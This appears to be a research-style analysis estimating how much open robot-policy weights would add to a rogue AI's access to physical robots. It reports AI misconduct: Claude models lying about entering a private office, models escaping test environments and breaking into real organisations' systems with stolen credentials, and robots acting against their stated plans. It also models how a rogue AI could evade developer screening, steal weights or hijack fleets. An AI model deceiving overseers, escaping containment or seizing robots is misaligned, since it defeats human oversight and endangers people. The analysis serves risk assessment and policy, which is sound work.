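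A developer with thousands of customers would probably use AI to review the camera images. Zhao and Yang tested how easily text can mislead an AI reviewer. They gave three models short clips of robots getting either closer to finishing a task or further from it. To check that a model was responding to the motion, they counted only clips that it judged correctly both forwards and in reverse. They then added one sentence to the clips of robots getting further from finishing, falsely saying that the task was advancing.

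GPT-6.1 Sol changed its correct answer on 32 of 91 clips after reading a false sentence in the log, but on none after reading a neutral sentence about how the camera had recorded the images. Qwen3.7 Flash changed 17 of 74 correct answers after the false sentence and three after the neutral one. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the counts were 16 of 95 and seven. A warning that the log might be wrong cut GPT-6.1 Sol's errors from 32 to one. The researchers wrote the false sentences and don't know how often real reviewers see such text. Still, a developer could easily reduce the risk by having the reviewer judge the images before it reads anything the customer has written.

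Records of an AI's plans have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes robots that produce a sensible plan and then act against it. A developer that read only the plan would find nothing wrong.

AI models also give false accounts of what they have done with a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

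Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so 62% is not an estimate of how often Claude lies about real robots. The result matters here because a suspicious developer would ask the customer early on what happened. Researchers can look up where a simulated robot went, but a developer would have only the images and messages from the customer's robot, and a rogue AI could control both.

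### Theft

A rogue AI might still copy closed weights from the developer's computers or, if the model runs locally, from a customer's robot.

Recent incidents show that AI models can get into real companies' systems. The OpenAI models that got out of their test environment in July 2026 reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Infobae also describes three of Anthropic's tests in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred records. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. These incidents are evidence about break-ins generally, and robot companies may protect their weights much better than those organisations protected their databases.

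Robot policies might be easier to steal than frontier models because they are smaller. O'Reilly's warning that a 100-gigabyte transfer would be conspicuous applies less to a closed policy that fits on a robot, because such a policy is probably closer in size to π0.5. AI C might not have to break in to get one.

Secrecy therefore delays access only while security holds. If the chance of theft were 10% a year, a policy would have a 73% chance of staying secret for three years. But if open policies trail closed ones by at most about 12 months, a stolen policy would have little advantage over an open one after the first year. Protecting the weights for that long would provide most of the delay that secrecy can offer, unless the policy had skills that open ones were much slower to acquire.

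### Choosing a range

None of the policies and incident reports above measures how likely a developer would be to refuse a rogue AI or cut it off in time. Any estimate therefore requires judgment, and a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

Anthropic's search of its own records is a reason not to assume quick detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the three break-ins but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked some of the transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Seven months is too long to use as a typical detection time, since Anthropic started the search only in July. But a company that deleted its logs after 55 days would no longer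 have had the January transcripts by then.

The calculation needs three numbers. Let r be the chance that the developer turns the AI away at the start, h the chance on each later day that it cuts the AI off, and T the number of days the job takes. The chance that the developer stops the AI in time is then

q = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − h)^T

The ranges below are judgments, chosen to fit the arrangements described above.

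| Arrangement | r | h | q for a one-day errand | q for four weeks of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted policy, open sign-up | 0–10% | 0–0.5% | 0–10% | 0–22% |
| Hosted policy, selected customers | 50–95% | 1–5% | 51–95% | 62–99% |
| Closed local policy, selected customers | 50–95% | 0–0.5% | 50–95% | 50–96% |

On these assumptions, selecting customers matters far more than monitoring them. The lower limit for selected customers is only 50% because a hired person or a plausible small company might pass the selection, and the AI might break into the computers of a customer who already has access. For a policy that runs offline, monitoring adds almost nothing, even over four weeks.

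The AI needs only one developer to accept it, so q can be much lower when several companies offer suitable policies. If three companies offered equally good policies and each had an independent 50% chance of stopping the AI, the chance that all three would stop it is only 12.5%. The possibility that the AI steals the weights also lowers q. If q were 60% and the AI had a 10% chance of stealing the policy after being stopped, q would fall to 54%.

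A developer could replace some of this guesswork with a test. With management's permission but without the abuse team's knowledge, an AI agent would apply for access and run a harmless robot job for four weeks. The developer would count how often its staff refused the agent or closed its account before the job was done. If they stopped none of 20 independent attempts, the true chance of stopping one could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, but that is low enough to reject the 50% in the four-world table for that developer and job.

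## Count the robots the AI could obtain and keep running

A rogue AI that has downloaded Praxis-1 still can't lift anything unless it has a robot to control. The effect of open weights therefore depends on how many robots the AI could get and how long they would keep working.

### Three ways to get a robot

An AI could buy or rent a robot through a person or a company, take over somebody else's, or use robots that people have put it in charge of.

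Open weights matter most for robots the AI buys, because cheap ones can do little on their own. The Chinese company Unitree sells its R1 humanoid as a remote-controlled machine and told The Robot Report that autonomy would take further development. The AI would have to download a policy to run the robot or control it directly.

A robot that the AI takes over may already have a policy. A robot that fetches medicines in an unstaffed pharmacy could fetch other small boxes for the AI, and the AI would need to download a policy only to give it a different kind of job. But many factory arms repeat a fixed program and have no cameras, so a policy that works from camera images would be useless on them until somebody added cameras.

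If a warehouse company puts an AI in charge of its robots, the AI gets policies that already work on them and staff who repair them. AI C, the model still inside a company's systems, could be in this position, so published weights would add little to its access. Such arrangements will probably become more common as interfaces like Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard spread. The company can take the robots back only if it notices something is wrong.

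### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the industry association IFR (2026), and installed more than 600,000 of them that year. Most of these robots are mechanical arms. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

Humanoids are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 15,000 shipped in 2025, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*, while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) estimates more than 18,000.

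Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives Smart Analytics Global's figure of 19,100. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total above 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000. Chinese industry bodies claim more, with one alliance counting over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes an official who put China's total above 40,000. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. For example, Unitree's own total for 2025 excludes two-armed robots on wheels.

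Even the lowest count is well above the 10,000 a year that Cotra and Lee discussed. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, while Cotra's example assumed only a doubling each year. But more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data rather than physical work. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, or about 4,000 robots in total. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 85% of demand to Chinese customers, so an AI would find few humanoids in a country like Finland.

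Robot dogs have been on sale for longer than humanoids. Unitree sold 33,294 robot dogs and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). A new consumer robot dog costs about $6,150, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026). A robot dog could carry a camera around a building, but it would need an arm to replace a server drive.

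### Robots with hands

The advertised price of a humanoid usually doesn't include hands. The details below come from Unitree, except the G1 EDU price, which MIT records as a quote to one of its laboratories in December 2025.

| Robot | Price | Hands | Extra computer for AI | Can the buyer program it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 AIR | $4,900 | None | None | No |
| R1 EDU | On request | Optional | Optional | Yes |
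| G1 | $13,500 | None | None | No |
| G1 EDU | $60,000 with hands | Optional | Yes | Yes |

Nobody seems to publish a count of humanoids that can walk, grip things and run a policy on board, but two figures give a rough idea. Unitree's humanoids sold for about $25,000 on average in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). If all 5,500 of that year's robots had been either basic G1s or $60,000 versions with hands, about a quarter, or some 1,400, would have had hands. AgiLink, the leading maker of robot hands, has produced just over 15,000 in total, enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. The number of robots with humanlike hands is therefore probably in the thousands. More have simple grippers, which are good enough for many jobs.

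A robot with a good connection has less need for an onboard computer. The G1, for example, has Wi-Fi, so a policy such as π0.5 could run on a workstation in the next room. Onboard computing matters more where the connection is poor or where one AI has to direct thousands of robots at once.

A basic G1 is 1.32 metres tall and can lift about 2 kilograms with each arm. If somebody fitted hands, it could hold a server drive but not a whole server. It couldn't reach the top of a full-height rack.

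A single arm might suit a small server room better. TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) describes one that costs about $1,450. CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that accepts several kinds of hand. An AI that can pay for its own computing could probably afford either.

### Delivery, charging and repair

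Unitree charges between $300 and $1,200 to ship an R1. The buyer has to clear it through customs and give a working phone number and email address. Top3DShop's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics* quotes three to six weeks for delivery of a $21,600 G1. Somebody then has to sign for the crate, unpack the robot and set it up in a room with power and a network connection. MIT's G1 came with a frame to hang it from but no straps.

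A G1 runs for up to two hours on a battery that takes two hours to charge, according to the supplier igus, so with one battery it can work at most half the day. Some robots also need a person to change the battery. Unitree's R1 can't change its own, but UBTech's Walker S2 can, according to Tech Edition's *Unitree launches R1, an affordable humanoid robot with impressive agility*. A robot arm that plugs into the wall has neither problem.

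Repairs are harder to avoid. Unitree's warranty covers a basic G1 for eight months, but a broken robot still needs repair before it can work again. The robot maker AgiBot told Global Times that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*).

Suppose an arm has a 1% chance of breaking down each day. It has a 75% chance of lasting four weeks but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. An AI with nobody to help would need about 90 arms running at the same time to have a 90% chance that at least one lasted the year, and they couldn't all reach the same rack. If somebody installed a new arm after each breakdown, seven arms would be enough.

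But a person who can install an arm can also replace a server drive, so the robot is worth having only if it needs less human attention than its jobs would need without it. In the server-room example, with five jobs a day, a robot that needed one visit a week would save the AI from having to find someone for up to 35 jobs, while one that needed a visit every day would save it very little.

Larger fleets need a substantial human staff. If each robot needed an hour of human attention a week, 1,000 robots would need 25 full-time workers. Robots could eventually repair one another, but they would have to be much better at precise work than the ones in RoboDojo's tests.

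If the AI rented robots, their owner would do some of these jobs. IDC found that customers' acceptance of leasing and subscriptions had doubled in a year, and AgiBot's smaller humanoids are already common in China's market for hired entertainment. A rental company has good reason to keep its robots working, but its technicians would also see the room where a robot was being used and could take the robot away.

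### Open designs still need parts

Some companies publish the design of the robot itself. On 15 October 2026, the Shanghai company RoboParty launched RP1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. According to RoboParty's *Born to Be Open* (2026), the release includes the design of the body, technical resources for the actuators (the motor units that move the joints), the firmware and the training software. RP1 can already walk, recover from a push and get up after a fall.

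An AI with all these files would still need somebody to make or buy the parts, assemble them and test the result. The standard version needs 24 working joints, a battery, sensors and a frame, and the hands are separate. RoboParty develops its own actuators and relies on quality control to make them respond consistently, which a workshop building a single copy would struggle to match. Since a finished G1 costs $13,500, building an RP1 from the files would probably make sense only for an AI that couldn't buy a robot.

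Open designs could help more with repairs, because the files show how the parts fit together and what could replace them. An owner who can rewrite the firmware also depends less on the manufacturer, who would find it harder to disable the robot. This kind of openness is separate from open weights, so an estimate of what a published policy adds should assume the same access to hardware designs in both columns of the four-world table.

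### RAND's warning about software updates

Buying robots is slow, so some researchers worry more about the ones already in use. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a hostile user of AI may need only one software update to take control of millions of robots, including self-driving cars, drones and household robots. They suggest that a state or a rogue AI might use a flaw common to many robots to give them all malicious instructions.

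Their table of threats, slightly shortened here, shows what different attackers might do.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalk or threaten leaders, staff and their families | Continuing campaign | Insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalk or threaten opponents | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
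| Individuals | Stalk people, extort money | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The table has no row for a rogue AI, although one with enough robots would presumably belong with the states. The table also concerns attacks, for which a robot might need to work for only a few hours, whereas an AI that wanted robots to maintain its servers would need them for months.

For RAND's warning to come true, an attacker would have to install new software on the robots, and the software would have to make them useful to the attacker. Open weights could supply part of that software, but they wouldn't get it past a robot's security.

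Whether millions is the right count also depends on the kind of harm. It may be about right for traffic chaos, since a hijacked car can block a road without handling objects. But Vermeer and colleagues' worst cases involve robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced model on board. Today's humanoids with hands probably number in the thousands, and their onboard computers are far too small to run a frontier model.

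### RAND's safeguards

Vermeer and colleagues want engineers to leave out any feature a robot doesn't need for its job and to make robots fail safely. Security standards would protect the robots against tampering and hacking. Laws would settle who is liable for harm and could ban the most dangerous combinations of features.

They also suggest that robots install updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers. Robots would broadcast their location and status, and keep away from places such as oil refineries when signalled by radio to do so. Authorised people could steer a robot away from danger or order it to shut down safely. Some robots would have limits on their speed, reach and strength.

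Vermeer and colleagues propose two restrictions on the AI itself. The first would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, out of the software that controls mobile robots. The second would bar AGI from building or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation and supervision. This second restriction covers both an AI that downloads Praxis-1 and one that writes its own control programs. A rule about downloads alone would not have covered the arm in Talwar and colleagues' study, because Qwen wrote the programs that controlled it.

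A rogue AI would ignore such a rule, so manufacturers would have to enforce it through the robot. The robot's controller could, for example, reject any software that no authorised person had approved. That might protect a warehouse's robots from a hijacker, but it would do little about a robot that an AI had bought through its own company, because the company could approve the software.

Vermeer and colleagues recognise some of these difficulties. They expect malicious builders to ignore bans and some legitimate companies to follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Inspectors might also struggle to check so many robots.

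### Security flaws and remote updates

Researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes one that could let an outsider control several Unitree models, and another in robot dogs running on four universities' networks. Forkast reports that Victor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics found Unitree's G1 sending sensor data to servers linked to China every five minutes, without the user's consent.

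Such flaws matter more when there are many identical robots. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October 2026 that the company had made between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире* (2026). A flaw in one G1 is likely to exist in many others, and an AI that had adapted a policy to one could reuse most of that work on the rest.

In July 2026, a US government review concluded that foreign-made mobile robots posed an unacceptable security risk, partly because attackers might "remotely commandeer" them. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), responded by generally refusing to authorise new foreign-made models. Its fact sheet describes vulnerabilities but no case of anyone taking over a fleet.

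The ban will reduce the supply of robots in the United States only gradually, because shops can still sell models that the FCC approved earlier and owners can keep using them. The FCC could revoke those approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*. Humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models* lists exemptions for industrial arms and stationary robots, which may be the most useful kinds for maintaining servers.

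Manufacturers can keep sending security updates to approved robots until 2029, according to *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026). If the FCC doesn't extend that date, flaws found later could remain in robots that people still use.

Unitree updates its robots over the internet. Its product page for the G1 doesn't mention remote disabling, but the company could presumably send an update that stopped a robot working. The update would fail if the robot was offline or its owner had replaced the firmware. An analyst should ask each manufacturer whether it can disable its robots remotely and whether it has tested this on a robot running someone else's policy.

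### One large fleet or many small ones

A manufacturer's power to update its robots also makes it a target. Hugging Face engineer Steven Palma argues in the company's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) that if robots in homes, farms and hospitals all depend on a closed central service, a mistake or failure there could affect every one of them. A rogue AI that took over the service could also affect them all.

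Suppose one company runs 10,000 robots and has a 1% chance each year of losing control of them all to an AI. Now suppose instead that 100 companies run 100 robots each, and each has an independent 1% chance. On average, the AI gets 100 robots a year in both cases. With one company, it has a 1% chance of getting all 10,000. With 100 companies, it has almost no chance of getting them all but a 63% chance of getting at least one fleet.

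Whether one large company or many small ones would be worse depends on how many robots the AI needs. An attack that needs thousands of robots is far more likely to succeed against the single large company. But 100 robots would be plenty to look after a few racks of servers, so an AI that needed only that would do better with many small companies to try. Large companies may also have better security, and could shut down a whole fleet quickly if they kept control of the shutdown system.

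The small companies' risks might not be independent, either. AgiBot and Unitree together ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, so 100 companies could easily share one flaw. Publishing weights wouldn't necessarily make the risks independent, because the companies might all run Praxis-1 through the same host. A closed policy that runs offline on each robot, by contrast, has no central service to capture.

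The count depends on who can command or update the robots. If open weights led owners to leave a central service and run their robots separately, AI C would have fewer robots to capture. Publishing the weights could then reduce AI C's access to robots, making the openness effect negative for that AI.

### Does inspection make robots safer?

Palma argues for open robotics mainly because outsiders can examine it. Researchers can test a company's claims, and regulators can see what they are regulating. If everything is closed, they have to trust the company's own reports. Palma compares this with cryptography, where experts trust published methods that have survived years of attack more than secret ones. Palma adds that secrecy mostly holds back researchers and regulators, because people with bad intentions don't wait for permission to work together.

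This argument is strong for robots that belong to other people. If researchers find a flaw in a published controller, its developer can fix it before an AI uses it to take over a warehouse. But inspection doesn't restrain an AI that runs its own copy of a policy, because the AI can refuse to install the fix. There may also be no flaw to find, since a policy that installs server drives correctly will do so for anyone who runs it.

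Palma also argues that safety rules belong at physical bottlenecks such as motors, batteries and factories, which people can't download. Palma's model is biosecurity, where companies that make DNA can screen and record orders. Robot sellers could similarly check who was buying. But DNA companies can look for dangerous sequences, while an order for one robot arm looks harmless. Like limits on accounts, checks on buyers would probably work mainly against large orders.

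Robots are also becoming easier to obtain. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News. Publishing weights did not put those robots on the market, but an AI can make more use of a free policy when robots are easier to get.

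## Combine the findings: a worked estimate for three kinds of AI

For a given task, an AI's access to robots is its chance of having a suitable robot multiplied by the success rate of the best control method available to it. The AI might control the robot itself, use a gated policy or run a downloaded one. Publishing a policy's weights raises that success rate only by the amount, if any, by which the downloaded policy outperforms the better of the other two methods.

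An AI that a developer turns away can still try to control the robot itself. If the gated policy would be as good as the published one, the calculation is short:

Openness effect = H × q × (D − S)

H is the chance of having a suitable robot, q is the chance that the developer stops the AI in time, D is the download's success rate, and S is the AI's success rate without a robot policy. If S is higher than D, the download has no effect on success. The four-world table left out the AI's own control of the robot, which is the same as setting S to zero.

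The formula gives the combined effect of all open policies. For a single new release, S should be the best option the AI already has, including older downloads. For example, FLUX 3 Action was limited to selected partners in July but now has a public version. An AI that could fall back on FLUX 3 Action, which scored 42.9%, would gain only 1.7 percentage points from a new policy that scored 46.2%, even before allowing for the difficulty of getting a robot.

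| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| D, best policy known to be open | 46.2% | Measured in simulation |
| S for AI A | 86% | Measured in simulation for a closed frontier model |
| S for AI B | 10.7% to 51.6% | Inferred from a weaker closed model |
| S for AI C | At least as high as D | Inferred from its position |
| q | 50% | Assumed |
| H for AI B | 5% | Assumed |

### AI A: the escaped frontier model

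Researchers at Apple built AMP1, a harness, which is the software that connects a model to the cameras and the arm. It includes no ready-made routines for grasping or placing, and it has the top score on RoboLab-120, 86.0%. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) reports that AMP1 scored 85.6% with Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. Both are closed frontier models, so the result is good evidence about AI A. Since 86% is well above 46.2%, openness adds nothing to AI A's success rate on these tasks.

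The same pattern held on a real robot arm. In 108 trials, nine on each of 12 tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 104 times, FLUX 3 Action 49 times and π0.5 30 times. Opus could clear the errors that make the arm stop, while for the other two a stop ended the trial. Without that advantage, Opus still succeeded 94 times.

Poor sensors would not change the answer, since Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% in simulation with no depth measurements and no information about where its cameras were. A poor harness could change it, though. Bagherieh and colleagues note that Opus 5.5 scored only 25.3% on 30 of RoboLab's tasks with another harness, Astranomy. If AI A could do no better than that, open policies would add about 10 points before accounting for hardware. A frontier model can probably write or copy a better harness, but the estimate depends on it doing so.

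Two-armed tasks are a more serious exception. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, Opus 5.5 started at 26.4%, while the leading entry, Q0-Preview, had 68.9%. If Q0-Preview is a policy that anyone can download, openness would add about 21 points on AI A's first day. Opus then practised each task up to 48 times, keeping notes and code between attempts, and reached 84.1% on arrangements it had not seen, at which point the download would add nothing. But the simulator reported whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the objects afterwards, and AI A would have to arrange both in a rented workshop.

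The AI could also combine a policy with its own control of the robot. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated tasks, three times each.

| Means of control | Success | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 90.0% | 10.5 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra chooses when to hand over to a policy | 58.3% | 4.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra corrects each movement the policy proposes | 96.7% | 14.8 minutes |

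Handing control to the policy made results worse because GPT-6 Astra relied on it too much. When GPT-6 Astra corrected the policy's proposals instead, it succeeded in four more attempts out of 60 than when it worked alone, which could easily be chance. If the gain is real and a developer would refuse the AI access half the time, open weights add about 3 percentage points for AI A instead of zero.

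Speed is the more likely benefit. In the real-arm trials, successful attempts took an average of 280 seconds with Opus 5.5, including 211 seconds of reasoning, and 44 seconds with FLUX 3 Action. Working without a break, one arm could make about 310 attempts a day with Opus and 1,960 with FLUX. If failures take no longer than successes and break nothing, FLUX would finish about 890 jobs a day and Opus about 300, despite FLUX's lower success rate. The gap was wider in Aggarwal and Welleck's gift-box test, where the times were 29 minutes and two minutes, enough for about 50 and 720 attempts a day.

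These figures overstate FLUX's usefulness somewhat, because it failed every trial on four of the 12 tasks, and more speed wouldn't help with those. They also apply only if an AI has enough work to fill the day, and five server-room jobs would take Opus 5.5 about 23 minutes. FLUX's advantage may not last either. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine frontier models controlled a real two-armed robot. The fastest model released by 9 July completed 12.4 parts of tasks an hour, and one released on 4 September completed 54.4.

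### AI B: the open model on one workstation

Talwar and colleagues' 67% success rate with a real arm can't be compared directly with a policy's 46.2% on RoboLab-120, because the tasks were different and their model worked from written guides.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a better stand-in, although its weights are closed. Running on AMP1, it succeeded in 51.6% of RoboLab-120 attempts with depth measurements and camera calibration, and in 10.7% without either. The table uses both figures and an assumed middle value of 40%.

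| AI B's own control | Without open policies | With open policies | Openness adds | With a 5% chance of a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 28.4% | 46.2% | 17.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 43.1% | 46.2% | 3.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 51.6% | 51.6% | 51.6% | 0 | 0 |

The AI can apply for the gated policy and control the robot itself if the developer refuses, so it doesn't have to choose one route in advance. Comparing the download only with the higher of the AI's own control and the 23.1% in the gated column of the four-world table therefore overstates what the download adds. That comparison gives 23.1 points in the first row and 6.2 in the second.

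With poor sensors, the openness effect depends heavily on how the developer screens customers. For a one-day errand, the earlier ranges for q imply an effect of at most 3.6 points if anyone can sign up for the gated policy, but 18 to 34 points if the developer selects its customers. With good sensors, the developer's checks hardly matter, because AI B does better on its own.

Memory may reduce the effect further. Qwen3.8-27B's weights took up roughly 27 of the 96 gigabytes on Talwar and colleagues' graphics chip, so Praxis-1, which needs 70, wouldn't quite fit beside them. AI B could use a compressed copy of Praxis-1 or a smaller policy. With the smaller Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which scores 36.8%, the effect in the first row falls to about 13 points.

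A stronger model's notes could help AI B as much as a robot policy would. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 19.3% after practicing on RoboDojo on its own, and 45.4% when Bagherieh and colleagues gave it the notes and code Opus 5.5 had written. Like the tools Claude wrote for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these notes would help whether or not robot policies were open.

### AI C: the model still inside a company

If AI C is at a robot company, it may already have the company's unpublished policies, in which case S is probably no lower than D and openness adds nothing. At a company without robots, AI C is still a frontier model, and the 86% applies to it as much as to AI A. But it has no robot there, and downloading open weights can't provide one.

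Open weights could even reduce AI C's access to robots if they led owners to leave a central service that AI C could capture. If owners took a fifth of 10,000 robots off the service, AI C would reach 2,000 fewer. The one-fifth figure is invented, but the loss could be larger than any gain in skill.

The main exception is an AI C that can send commands to robots but can't reach the company's policies, perhaps because those are stored on separate computers. If it is a weak model, its position is much like AI B's, except that it already has the robots. With H at 100% instead of 5%, the first row of AI B's table would give the full 17.8 points.

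### Longer jobs

Suppose a job consists of ten tabletop tasks in a row and the robot has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each task 86% of the time, it has a 22% chance of completing the job. If it succeeds 46.2% of the time, the chance is 0.04%.

Small errors in the success rate change both figures substantially. Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of Gemini 4 Argon's 173 failures to faults in the benchmark, such as objects the gripper couldn't hold and a checker that rejected correct results. On the 95 tasks without these problems, Gemini succeeded 96.2% of the time, which would raise its chance of finishing ten in a row to 68%. Praxis-1's score should be adjusted in the same way, but even if all its successes came from those 95 tasks, its success rate on them would be only 58.4%, giving it a 0.5% chance of finishing ten in a row.

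Retries help both. If the robot could try each task three times, and the tries were independent, its chance of finishing all ten would be 97% with a success rate of 86% per try and 18% with a rate of 46.2%. But real tries are not independent. Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5 both failed the same two RoboLab tasks in all ten attempts. Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of attempts in which every movement succeeded, but 40.3% of those with one or two failed movements.

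Long jobs can make the openness effect smaller for AI B, because a policy has to be fairly good before publishing it makes any difference to them. With poor sensors and no retries, AI B would almost certainly fail a ten-task job with or without the download. With three tries per task, the download would give it an 18% chance of success, and openness would add about 9 percentage points before accounting for hardware.

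### Which input matters most at each scale

For a single errand, AI A's access depends mostly on H. AI A can already control the arm, so doubling its chance of getting an arm would double its access, while the openness effect would stay at zero. For AI B, the most important input is S, because a depth camera and good calibration could reduce the openness effect from 17.8 points to zero.

For four weeks of server upkeep, the rate of mistakes that the robot can't undo matters most. Leet and colleagues found that when the stronger models scored badly, the cause was usually an accident, such as knocking an object off the table or bumping a safe shut too early. If one upkeep job in 100 ended in such an accident, the AI would have a 24% chance of getting through 140 jobs without one. Opus 5.5's four failures in 108 real trials were all spills or a bowl rolling off the table, and at that rate the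 chance would be about 0.5%. A downloaded model would help AI A with upkeep only if it caused fewer accidents than the AI did, and a benchmark's success rate doesn't measure that.

For a whole supply chain, the estimate depends mostly on how many people the AI still needs. Control gets harder as robots become more complex. On Aggarwal and Welleck's 25 easier tasks, the three frontier models succeeded 18 to 35% of the time with fixed arms and at most 20% with arms on a moving base. With humanoids, only Opus 5.5 completed any of the three tasks. It kicked a football, but the robot fell over while doing so. There were few tasks with each kind of robot, so the exact rates are unreliable. No evidence supports using 46.2% in the formula for a mine or a chip factory, even though the result would look precise.

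### Mistakes that change the answer

The easiest mistake is to treat simulated scores as real ones, and an estimate that names no physical robot probably contains it. π0.5 happened to score almost the same in simulation on RoboLab-120 (28.0%) as on Apple's real arm (27.8%), but it finished only 12.8% of RoboDojo's real attempts. Simulation also doesn't show damage to the robot. Leet and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real arms after 33 trials because its unsafe commands had damaged the hardware. In Leet and colleagues' own tests, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes reasoned for so long that an arm overheated while holding its position.

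The mistake of crediting progress to openness is harder to spot because the two often occur together. *VIA* (2026) describes an interface through which general-purpose models control robots. With the same interface, success rose from 38% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The improvement came from the models and did not require anyone to publish a robot policy. A simple check is to redo the calculation without the download and count any gain that remains as progress.

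Adding AI A's 86% to the download's 46.2% is obviously double counting, because the total exceeds 100%. An analyst can also double count less obviously, by treating Praxis-1 on a hosting company's servers and a downloaded copy as independent chances. They are the same policy and will tend to fail at the same tasks.

Some estimates leave out H, which is the same as assuming that robots are free. For AI B with poor sensors, this raises the estimate from 0.9 points to 17.8. If doubling the price of a robot doesn't change the result, the estimate leaves out hardware. H can also depend on how the AI controls the robot. AMP1 needed only a new description of the robot and its cameras to work with one arm, two arms or a moving base, whereas a downloaded policy may need fine-tuning for each.

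An estimate of access to robots also doesn't measure how much physical work the AI can get done, because it leaves out hiring people, which is usually the easiest option. Suppose AI B could hire someone who would do an errand 90% of the time, and would use a robot only if that failed. The 17.8 points would shrink to 1.8 before accounting for hardware and to less than 0.1 after.

Finally, the inputs may come from different dates. Combining the 5.5% that Berman and colleagues reported for direct control in July 2026 with Praxis-1's autumn score would give AI A an openness effect of about 20 points before hardware, whereas the November figure is zero. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best models' scores on their real-robot tasks doubled every 53.9 days between July and October. That can't continue for long, since the best score is already 48.4% out of a possible 100%, but at that pace a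 three-month-old figure for S may be far too low.
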